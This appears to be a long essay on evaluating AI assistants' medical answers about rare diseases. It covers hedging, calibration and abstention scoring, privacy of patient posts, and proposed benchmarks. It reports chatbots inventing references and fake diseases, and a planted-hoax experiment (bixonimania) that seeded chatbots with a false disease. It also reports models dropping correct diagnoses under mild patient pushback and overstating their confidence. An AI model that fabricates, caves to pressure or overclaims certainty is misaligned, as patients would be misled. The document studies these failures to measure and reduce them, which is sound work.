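The emergency signs are specific because a frightened parent can't tell from "seek help if you are concerned" which symptoms are emergencies. Assistants also misjudge urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

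The answer separates the published cases from the posts and describes what each report found. An assistant can do this only if it has opened the reports. ScienceAlert describes a test of the free versions of five chatbots in February 2025. None produced a fully accurate list of references in 25 attempts, and some of the papers they listed didn't exist.

The parents could see that their children became floppy, but not whether the medicine was responsible, so in its answer the assistant accepts only the observation. It gives no percentage because it would have to invent one. A phone call and a question about the dose take so little effort that they make sense even if the suspicion is probably wrong.

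If the assistant lists what would change its conclusion, the mother will know what to ask the group. The list may also help the assistant resist pressure. It has no reason to change its answer if she replies that she just knows the medicine is to blame, because that isn't on the list, but it should change its answer if she replies that one boy restarted the medicine and became floppy again.

The obvious weakness of this answer is its length. *CARE-Bench* warns against long replies that mix self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, because a lay reader may not know what to do first. The assistant could send only the first paragraph and wait for the mother's reply before sending the rest, which would also let it consider what she says about her daughter's other medicines.

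### When "ask your doctor" is empty

The girl's neurologist can examine her, check her other medicines, order blood tests and change the dose. None of this requires having seen another child with the disease, so "ask your doctor" is useful advice about the medicine. It's much less useful for finding out whether children with this disease react differently from other children.

Many doctors would know little about a patient's rare disease. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, asked 11 doctors at leading Chinese hospitals about the 121 diseases on China's first official list of rare diseases. Seven said they could diagnose 15 or fewer. The only paediatrician knew of 65 but reported being able to diagnose 10. Two senior specialists in prenatal diagnosis said they could diagnose 71 and 98. The researchers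 chose doctors they had access to, and the doctors rated themselves, but diseases on a national list are probably better known than most rare diseases.

When the doctor has never seen the disease, the assistant should suggest a question and someone the doctor can send it to. In the United States, for example, the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD) has a network of 46 centres of excellence. If no centre has experience with the disease, the assistant should say so, and the doctor and the family can at least agree on what to watch for and when to reduce the dose.

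Some families would like professionals to join their online groups. Yabumoto, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Rare Disease Social Media Group Participants*, surveyed 1,053 members of 103 Facebook groups about genetic counsellors, who explain inherited diseases and tests to families. On a scale from 0 to 10, median interest was 9 in a counsellor who joined the group and answered questions, but only 5 in one who sent information through the moderator. But there are only about 7,000 genetic counsellors in the world, and most work in North America.

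An assistant can also help a family make better use of a short appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot among 802 US adults, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One kind followed set steps, such as asking about symptoms, explaining what to expect and drawing up questions for the doctor. The other had only minimal instructions. After using the structured kind, 73.8% of people felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% for the other, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%.

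The researchers work at Google, and people completed the survey after only about half of the conversations. Clinicians also rated the structured conversations as more thorough, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with how patients felt, so a patient may feel well prepared without being so. Only 95 conversations had a follow-up two weeks later, too few to show much about whether the appointments went better.

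### How wording affects reliance

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people who read a model's standard explanations tend to overestimate how accurate its answers are. One remedy is for the model to express doubt.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were deliberately wrong. For some people, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers hedged right and wrong answers alike.

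| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges ("it's not clear") had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. People who saw impersonal hedges also agreed significantly less with hedged answers (70.9%) than with unhedged ones (84.7%). So the experiment shows that hedging can help, but not that first-person hedges reduce overreliance more than impersonal ones.

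People without the AI did about as well as those who saw first-person hedges, because nearly all of them searched the web. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future.

Every question in the experiment had an answer that somebody knew, but some questions about a rare disease may never have been studied. "I'm not sure" suggests looking elsewhere, while "nobody has studied this" could save a parent a night of searching. An assistant should say that nobody has studied a question only after a proper search, and should say where it looked.

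Hedging helps most when the hedged answers are wrong. In a task unrelated to medicine, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedging all the wrong answers and none of the right ones cut people's acceptance of the wrong answers from 59% to 34%, with little effect on their acceptance of the right ones. When the system chose which answers to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of the right answers it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, and acceptance of the wrong answers it didn't hedge rose slightly. None of the effects of the system's own hedges was statistically significant, but hedging some answers could plausibly make people more likely to accept an assistant's unhedged mistakes.

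More detail about uncertainty doesn't always make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more, and showing a separate score for each step of its reasoning made them check other sources less. No version reliably improved accuracy. The better answer to the mother also marks uncertainty at several points, and she might treat those markings as a substitute for calling the neurologist.

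General warnings have a different weakness. A parent needs to know which part of an answer is weak, and she can't learn that from a warning that applies equally to every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with fuller explanations of AI's risks among 500 people. The explanations lowered trust in AI for health information but did not make people more confident about when to rely on it.

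Citations may help more than explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a link for about a third of questions, though they reported using their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. An assistant should therefore describe a source's findings and weaknesses in its answer, rather than rely on people to open the link.

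People react differently when an AI declines to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make financial decisions with an AI that sometimes withheld its advice. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable then accepted more of the advice it did give, while others tended to accept less. If the same is true in medicine, a parent with ten years' experience may take "nobody knows" better than one whose child was diagnosed last week. The newer parent may need more help with what to do next.

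### When the model knows and the user still gets it wrong

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people use a model, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to the press release, Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), 1,298 people in the UK worked on everyday medical scenarios, such as a cold, anaemia or gallstones. They had to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a GP. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual resources, such as a search engine. They also tested the models on the same ten scenarios without users.

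| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than those who used their usual resources. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, people often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. All three models are now old, and the participants were reading about imaginary illnesses. The mother in the example knows far more about her daughter than the participants could about a scenario, and a current model might ask her better questions.

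Even so, the gap in identifying conditions is too large for an assistant to assume that users will mention what matters. The mother may not think to mention a second medicine her daughter has taken for years. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that models should ask key questions first and leave a summary a clinician can use. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66.

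The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so better conversations wouldn't prevent every error. An assistant that correctly identifies a drug reaction could still give the wrong advice about the next dose.

### How patient knowledge reaches the model

A model can get patients' knowledge from its training text, a live search, a patient association's collection, or the user. It can answer from its training text without searching, but it usually can't determine where that knowledge came from, how many people reported it, or whether they later corrected it.

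A live search can find a post from last week and show the user its source, but it can't open private groups and may return the same story several times. The user can answer questions and supply details that no search would find. But the mother in the example is passing on other parents' stories, so the assistant can't ask those parents when their children's symptoms began.

An association could do better by collecting the missing numbers. Its entry on the seizure medicine might read: "We asked 34 families in May. Nineteen had used it, and five of their children became floppy in the first month. Two restarted it, and the problem came back in one." An assistant that retrieved this entry could report how many children had taken the medicine and what happened when two of them restarted it, which the six posts don't show.

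Zhong and colleagues' study shows why somebody would have to check such entries. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B, a small free model, descriptions of the 121 diseases on the Chinese list and asked it for a diagnosis. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 47.9% to 79.3%, but the collection it searched consisted of ChatGPT-4o's answers to the same 121 descriptions. The result therefore doesn't show how much retrieval would help with a new patient.

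The researchers deliberately left ChatGPT-4o's mistakes in the collection, and the small model consistently failed on those cases. Based on the totals, it must have repeated a wrong diagnosis from the collection at least eight times. It also got glycogen storage disease wrong with retrieval, even though the stored answer was correct and the model had been right without retrieval. If an association's entry contained an error, an assistant might repeat it to every family that asked.

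Current projects mostly start from the medical literature. In March 2026, the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD) announced a library of more than 3,000 summaries of rare diseases (*National Organization for Rare Disorders and OpenEvidence Partner*, 2026). OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, will draft them from published research, specialists will help review them, and NORD will support versions for patients. This should make the literature easier to use, but the announcement doesn't mention patients' reports as a source, so the library may not include a reaction known only to parents.

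RareShare, an online network for rare disease patients, is considering a chatbot. Its *Spring 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes a tool that would link users to existing AI systems and let them compare information from different sources. RareShare asked for members' views before building it, which is sensible because members would have to trust the tool.

### Consent and privacy

Removing names does little to protect people with an ultra-rare disease. Of the 60 known patients in the example, about 30 are girls. If one patient in ten lives in the Netherlands, about three of those girls are Dutch, and probably only one is four years old. Anyone who reads about "a four-year-old Dutch girl" with this disease could work out who she is. Because of this risk, Blease and colleagues published only totals from their survey of 115 patients and parents.

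Many families share personal information in Facebook support groups despite worrying about privacy on the site. For *Facebook Support Groups for Pediatric Rare Diseases*, Titgemeyer and Schaaf (2022) surveyed 231 members of groups for 12 rare diseases in 2019, nearly all of them parents. Although 61.5% worried about privacy on Facebook in general, only 29.9% worried about it in their own group, and 70.6% had posted a personal picture there. About 41% would share their experiences in a public group, and about 39% would not.

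These parents were writing for other parents, before AI assistants were in common use. Their posts aren't evidence that they would agree to an AI company using them, and their children had even less say. When the mother pasted six posts into the assistant, she shared other families' medical details without asking, though she had a good reason. The assistant needed to know only what happened, when, at what dose, and whether the reports were independent. It could suggest that she leave out names, photographs and places, and it should never help anyone identify a child in a post.

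Counting cases accurately can conflict with protecting patients' privacy. To learn whether a post and a case report describe the same child, someone has to compare ages, dates and symptoms, which are the details most likely to identify her. A patient association can do this better than an assistant because it can ask the family. It could then publish only the number of separate children, not their ages or countries.

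The association should also ask families for permission to use their reports in an AI system, separately from permission to join a group or registry. A family that changes its mind can have its report deleted from a searchable collection, but developers can't easily remove it from a model already trained on it. This is a good reason to keep patients' reports in a searchable collection rather than in training data.

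In September 2025 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions, adopted an opinion on AI and rare diseases. It called for EU-wide ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare and more data sharing across borders. Sharing would help researchers find enough patients to study, but would also give more people access to records that could identify a child.

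## How can one test an assistant for invention, overconfidence and misplaced deference?

A researcher can test for invention by asking an assistant about something that doesn't exist, and for overconfidence by comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right. To test for misplaced deference, the researcher can attribute the same claim to different sources and check whether the answer changes. Versions of all three tests exist, but very few cover rare diseases, and patients have hardly ever judged the answers.

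| Fault | Tests that exist | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Asking about made-up diseases, symptoms and tests | Also scoring how often an assistant denies real but obscure diseases |
| Overconfidence | Measuring how often models guess on general knowledge; repeating and rewording simple everyday questions | Doing both with questions about rare diseases |
| Misplaced deference | Naming different sources for invented facts; having simulated patients insist on a wrong diagnosis | Attributing true and false medical claims to a patient group, a journal or nobody |

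### What studies of rare diseases have scored

Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *An Underexplored Frontier*, reviewed research from January 2022 to March 2026 on language models that explain rare diseases to patients. They found 12 studies, while a 2024 review of patient education across all of medicine had found 201. All 12 tested a version of ChatGPT. Three also tested Gemini, two tested Perplexity, and every other model appeared in one study. The diseases included narcolepsy, sarcoma, familial Mediterranean fever and 28 rare kidney diseases.

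In a typical study, researchers drew up a list of questions, put them to one or more chatbots, and asked clinicians to rate the answers. ChatGPT's answers were roughly 70% to 100% accurate. That is a decent result for questions clinicians can answer, but it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles questions they can't. Only three studies based their questions on material from patient organisations or health websites, so most of the lists probably reflect what clinicians think patients ask.

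Accuracy was the most common measure in the studies Zhan and colleagues reviewed, though they count it in eight studies in one place and ten in another. Fewer than half looked at whether answers were readable or complete, and two considered empathy. Zhan and colleagues don't list calibration among the measures and leave it to future research. Nine studies used only English, including the one on familial Mediterranean fever, which mostly affects people who speak Turkish, Arabic or Hebrew.

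Patients took almost no part in these studies. Two studies, one on kidney diseases and one on podcasts about rare epilepsies, included patient advocates or community representatives among the raters. The other studies with human raters used clinicians, other experts or information professionals.

### Giving a model something false

One can test for invention by putting a single false detail into an otherwise ordinary case. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Six models, including GPT-4o, produced 5,400 answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the made-up detail.

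Without a warning, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%. When the researchers added one line to the prompt reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, the average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Making the models' answers less random had no significant effect. Mount Sinai's announcement, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, quotes a researcher as saying the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but the average rate fell by only a third.

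Some of the same researchers later repeated the test with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, worse than GPT-4o. With a warning in the prompt, the rate was 7.67%, much better than GPT-4o with a warning. Which model did better therefore depended on a sentence that patients never see. Anyone choosing an assistant for patients should test the finished product, including its developer's hidden instructions, because results for the bare model may not carry over.

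Larger and newer tests show the same weakness. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 nonexistent terms derived from real concepts. In some conditions, the average hallucination rate reached 86.7%. Even leading models often failed to abstain, especially when the question was worded as if the thing existed. Patients' questions are nearly always worded that way. For example, a father whose son has been diagnosed with a disease asks what the boy should eat.

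### The fake disease

Unlike those experiments, which put the false detail in the question, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, put one on the web. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screens, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before other scientists review them.

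The preprints were deliberately absurd. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements mentioned colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included a statement that it was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a fairly rare condition, Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit. The chatbots gave such answers both to questions that named the disease and to questions about discoloured eyelids. Some scientists also cited the preprints, evidently without reading them.

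The experiment showed that a few web pages can be enough to get a fake disease into chatbots' answers. It did not produce an error rate, and the chatbots were the versions available in spring 2024. The result is worrying for rare diseases because a real ultra-rare disease may also have only a few pages about it, so an assistant can't reject everything with so little support.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Asking a current assistant about bixonimania wouldn't be a fair repeat, because the hoax is now famous enough to have a Wikipedia page. A new test would need a new invented disease, and publishing a fake paper about it would probably mislead more scientists. A safer method, so far only proposed, would be to put the fake paper in a private collection and let the assistant search only there.

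### Denying a real disease

A model could pass all of these tests by treating every name it didn't recognise as fake. It would then tell some people with ultra-rare diseases that their disease doesn't exist, as doctors will already have told a few of them. The warning that helped GPT-5 might make this worse. The published rates cover only made-up details, so they don't measure whether the warned model also started doubting real ones.

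A fair test would therefore mix made-up diseases with real ones that have very few papers, and would separate three kinds of reply:

| Reply | If the disease is made up | If the disease is real |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the disease | Invention | Correct, if the details are |
| Says it doesn't know the disease and asks for a source | Correct | Acceptable, but less helpful than an answer |
| Says the disease doesn't exist | Correct, perhaps by luck | Denial |

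Admitting ignorance is the only reply that is never a serious mistake, and it is the only honest one if the model's training ended before researchers named the disease.

Testing whether an assistant invents diseases, but not whether it denies real ones, can reverse a ranking. Suppose two assistants are each asked about 100 made-up diseases and 100 real ones. The first describes 8 of the made-up diseases as real and denies that 40 of the real ones exist. The second describes 15 of the made-up diseases as real and denies that 5 of the real ones exist. A test for invention alone would favour the first assistant, although it made 48 serious errors in total and the second made 20.

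The errors also differ in how much harm they do. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026), five models answered 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. The researchers graded errors by severity as well as counting them, because a made-up treatment protocol may affect a clinician's actions quite differently from a made-up citation. For patients, an invented dose is far worse than a wrong exon count, and a single hallucination rate doesn't show the difference.

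### Scoring confidence

To measure an assistant's calibration, a researcher sorts its answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between average confidence and share correct).

The Brier score works on single answers. It is the average of

(stated probability of being right − outcome)²,

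where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and an assistant that always said 50% would score 0.25.

Suppose an assistant answers 60 questions about the better-known rare diseases and gets 57 right (95%). It also answers 40 questions about ultra-rare diseases and gets 13 right (32.5%). In total it gets 70 of 100 right. Its scores depend on what it says about its confidence:

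| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% for the better-known diseases, 32.5% for the ultra-rare ones | 0 | 0.12 |

The assistant that says 90% every time does no better on the Brier score than one that always says 50%. The assistant that says 70% every time has an overall calibration error of zero, but its answers to a parent asking about an ultra-rare disease are less than half as reliable as they sound. The Brier score reveals this problem because it improves when an assistant can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Any test for rare diseases should also calculate the calibration error separately for ultra-rare diseases, which would reveal the same problem.

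Current models may not vary their stated confidence enough for this to work well. Manoranjan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and nearly every leading diagnosis got a 4 or a 5. This was true regardless of the model's internal certainty, which the researchers could estimate for six of the models from the probabilities of the words. Models also abandoned diagnoses they had rated 5 after a simulated patient mildly disagreed. MedGemma-27B abandoned 26.7% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 93.5%.

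### When should an assistant abstain?

Patients seldom see a percentage, so it may matter more whether the assistant answers at all. A test can give 1 point for a right answer, take away 3 for a wrong one, and give 0 for abstaining. If the assistant has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. An assistant that wants the best score should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The penalty sets the threshold, so a test could use a penalty of 9 for doses, which puts the threshold at 90%, and a penalty of 1 for tips on where to find a support group, which puts it at 50%.

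If the assistant in the example answers everything, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong and scores 70 − 90 = −20. If it abstains on the 40 questions about ultra-rare diseases, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong and scores 57 − 9 = 48. The first version has the higher ordinary accuracy, at 70% compared with 57%.

The penalty of 3 is arbitrary, but the choice hardly matters in this case. Abstaining gives up 13 right answers to avoid 27 wrong ones, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

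The more serious problem is that this scoring treats "I don't know" and "nobody knows" alike. When no one has studied a question, "nobody has studied this" is correct and should earn the full point. An assistant that gives that answer to a question with a published answer should lose 3 points, because it discourages the patient from looking further. A version of AA-Omniscience that covers rare diseases and includes unanswered questions is still a proposal.

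### How many questions are enough?

Small tests can be misleading. One of the 12 studies in the scoping review asked ChatGPT ten questions about fibromuscular dysplasia and found no significant difference between its performance and that of physicians, but a test that small was very unlikely to detect one. If a model gets nine out of ten questions right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

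A fifty-question test leaves wide uncertainty about a model's accuracy. If a model gets 35 of 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 56% to 81%. If 20 of the questions concern ultra-rare diseases and it gets 7 of those right, the interval for its accuracy on them is about 18% to 57%.

Penalties widen the range further, because each wrong answer moves the score by so much. These are the ranges in which 95% of results would fall, scaled to 100 questions:

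| | True score | Test of 50 questions | Test of 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | −20 | −71 to 31 | −36 to −4 |
| Abstains on ultra-rare diseases | 48 | 26 to 70 | 41 to 55 |

With only 50 questions, the reckless version could look useful by luck. Rare but dangerous errors are even harder to rule out. By the rule of three, an assistant that invents no doses in 50 answers may still invent them up to 6% of the time.

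If only seven papers exist on a disease, nobody can write 500 sensible questions about it, so a test of that size would have to pool many diseases and report the results by how rare they are. A patient association could still write 20 questions about its own disease. That would be enough to catch a gross fault, such as confusing the disease with a more common one, but too few to choose between two good assistants.

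### Asking again in other words

A model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured this by putting each of 544 questions to 18 models six times. The questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants.

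Their strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four versions right four times each, or 16 answers in a row. One wrong answer can lower it sharply. If a model answers one version correctly in five of its six tries, only five of the 15 ways to pick four tries leave out the wrong answer. Its score for the family is therefore at most 33%, even though it was right 83% of the time on that version.

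| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Repeating a question would expose only the inconsistent errors. Rewording it can expose the consistent ones, because among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors in only one of the four versions. A user who happened to ask that version would get a wrong answer, and might well get it again on repeating the question.

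These results don't measure medical knowledge. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that had changed. This kind of error could easily matter for rare diseases. For example, an assistant could give standard advice for muscle weakness to someone whose rare muscle disease makes it dangerous.

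Kelly and colleagues also looked for hedging in the wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. They did not label hedging in the right answers, so a model that hedges on everything would score as well as one that hedges when it is likely to be wrong.

In a proposed medical version, testers would pose each question as a patient, a parent and a nurse, with and without medical terms, and repeat each variant several times. The facts in the answer should stay the same. The testers should also change details that ought to alter the answer, such as the child's weight in a question about dose. Otherwise, an assistant could pass by ignoring details.

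### Does the label change the answer?

Existing experiments on deference either used invented facts unrelated to medicine or mainly measured how well models resist false medical claims.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) comes closer to testing labels. It challenges a model's medical answer with a false claim backed by no evidence, one fabricated study, or unnamed experts and fabricated guidelines. However, the wording gets firmer as the cited support gets stronger, from "I don't think that's right" to "I have to strongly disagree". If a model gives in more often to the guidelines, the firmer tone could be the reason.

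A better test, which nobody seems to have run on patient communities, would change only the label. The researcher would collect claims about rare diseases, half of them true and half false, and present each one in three separate conversations:

- "A patient group reports that people with this disease often wake during anaesthesia."
- "A journal article reports that people with this disease often wake during anaesthesia."
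- "People with this disease often wake during anaesthesia."

The assistant would state the probability that each claim is true, and the researcher would measure how far each label shifted that probability from the one the assistant gave without a label.

Each claim serves as its own control, so this test takes fewer questions than a test of accuracy. If shifts typically vary by about 20 points from claim to claim, 50 claims would be enough to estimate the average shift to within about 5.5 points.

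Suppose an assistant gave these average probabilities:

| | No label | Patient group | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 50% | 45% | 70% |
| False claims | 30% | 26% | 52% |

The journal label raises the assistant's probability by 20 points for true claims and 22 for false ones, while the patient group label lowers both slightly, so the assistant isn't using either label to tell true claims from false ones. If every claim got the average probability for its category, the Brier score would be 0.17 without a label, 0.18 with the journal label and 0.19 with the patient group label, so both labels would make the assistant's judgement slightly worse.

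The test shouldn't require a shift of zero, though. The researcher assigned the labels at random, but outside the test a journal article usually has more evidence behind it than an unsigned statement, so it is sensible for an assistant to have learned to give it more weight. The right shift depends on the claim. A patient group deserves at least as large a shift as a journal on what an attack feels like, while the journal should usually count for more on whether a drug slows the disease. The researcher would therefore have to separate the results by kind of question, and an assistant with the same shifts for both kinds would fail.

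The test could also vary the evidence. One version of a claim might mention that the symptom returned when three patients restarted the drug, and another that three members had retold one story. A good assistant should change its estimate a lot in response to the first and hardly at all in response to the second. If the word "journal" changes its estimate by 20 points and the restarts change it by 3, the assistant is judging the claim by its source and neglecting the evidence.

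Stated probabilities may hide some of this, because models vary them so little. The researcher should also ask the assistant what the patient should do. An assistant might put the probability at 45% under every label and still recommend telling the anaesthetist only when the claim is attributed to a journal.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

If asked whether lithium slows ALS, a model could appear to weigh patients' claims well when it was only recalling the failed trials, which were almost certainly in its training data. Researchers call this leakage. Old forum claims that someone has since tested are the natural material for a deference test, but they are also the most likely to leak.

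One remedy is to use claims that researchers settle only after a model's training has ended. The models would give their probabilities with web search off, and the tester would score them once the results appeared. MAGNET, the trial of lithium in people with two copies of a particular gene variant, would be suitable if the models answered before its results came out. The method is fair but slow, and each trial provides only one claim. Claims from trials with no published results could not be scored, so the remaining claims might be easier or more positive than average.

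The other remedy is to test the assistant on an invented disease. The answers can't be in any model's training data, and the researcher decides what is true of the disease. Manoranjan and colleagues had a model generate names for made-up conditions, then checked that none was an English word or close to a known medical term.

In a more ambitious test, which is only a proposal, a researcher could invent several hundred diseases with one drug each and decide at random which drugs cause fainting. A simple simulation would then generate patients and their posts, including coincidental faints, copied stories and members who stay silent. Because the researcher set all the rates, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that each drug causes fainting, and the researcher can compare the assistant's answer with it without needing an expert on the disease. However, the rates would be guesses, so an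 assistant might do well in the simulation and badly on a real forum. It might also detect that the disease is fictional and treat the task as a puzzle.

Both remedies become less effective once the questions are public, because future models can learn them. Kelly and colleagues therefore published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. A test for rare diseases should do the same, and its made-up diseases should never appear on an open web page, where an assistant might find them and present them to a patient as real.

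### Who should write the reference answers?

The questions about real diseases still need reference answers, and for many of them no expert has one. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of open-ended health answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. It contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the replies. Models at the time scored a third lower in their worst cases than on average, and they were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

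One of HealthBench's themes is "responding under uncertainty", according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Written criteria suit uncertain questions better than a single correct answer does. A criterion can add points for mentioning that the evidence consists of two case reports, or deduct them for calling a drug safe on that basis. But whoever writes the criterion has to know that there are two case reports. HealthBench's 262 physicians work in 26 specialties, and Orphanet lists more than 6,000 rare diseases, so each physician would have to cover over 20 diseases, most of which they would never have seen.

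For such questions, the reference should describe the state of the evidence instead of giving a verdict. For the seizure medicine in the previous section, it might list the two case reports and the number of families who had used the medicine, state that nobody knows how common the reaction is, and require a warning against stopping suddenly. An assistant would lose points for calling the medicine safe or clearly dangerous.

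Patients and clinicians could write different parts of these references. Patients are best placed to supply the questions and to write the criteria on what symptoms feel like and how people manage day to day. Clinicians should write the criteria on doses and emergencies, even if they have never treated the disease, because they know the drug. Someone trained in judging evidence should check what both groups write about whether a treatment works. If patients and clinicians still disagree after discussing it, the test should accept either answer and record the disagreement.

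A patient group that evaluates an assistant would be marking its own claims. If its members believe a diet helps, they may write a reference answer that rewards the assistant for recommending it. This is a good reason to have an outsider check claims about treatment, although clinicians have a similar conflict when they mark answers about their own practice. A group should also recruit some people who were recently diagnosed or rarely post, since its most active members may share views that others don't.

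Patients could judge whether an answer was clear, respectful and useful for deciding what to do that evening, but others would still need to check its accuracy, including any dose.

Using an AI model to mark the answers would save a lot of work, and it can be accurate when there is a reference to mark against. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the marker in their test, and when Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures, it rated only 3% of them as possibly right. Without a reference, the marker would have to rely on what its training data included about the disease, and it would probably have the same gaps as the model it was marking.

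Each reference answer also needs a date and a list of its sources. For example, "Nobody knows" may be the right answer about lithium and the gene variant until MAGNET's results come out, but it should lose points afterward.
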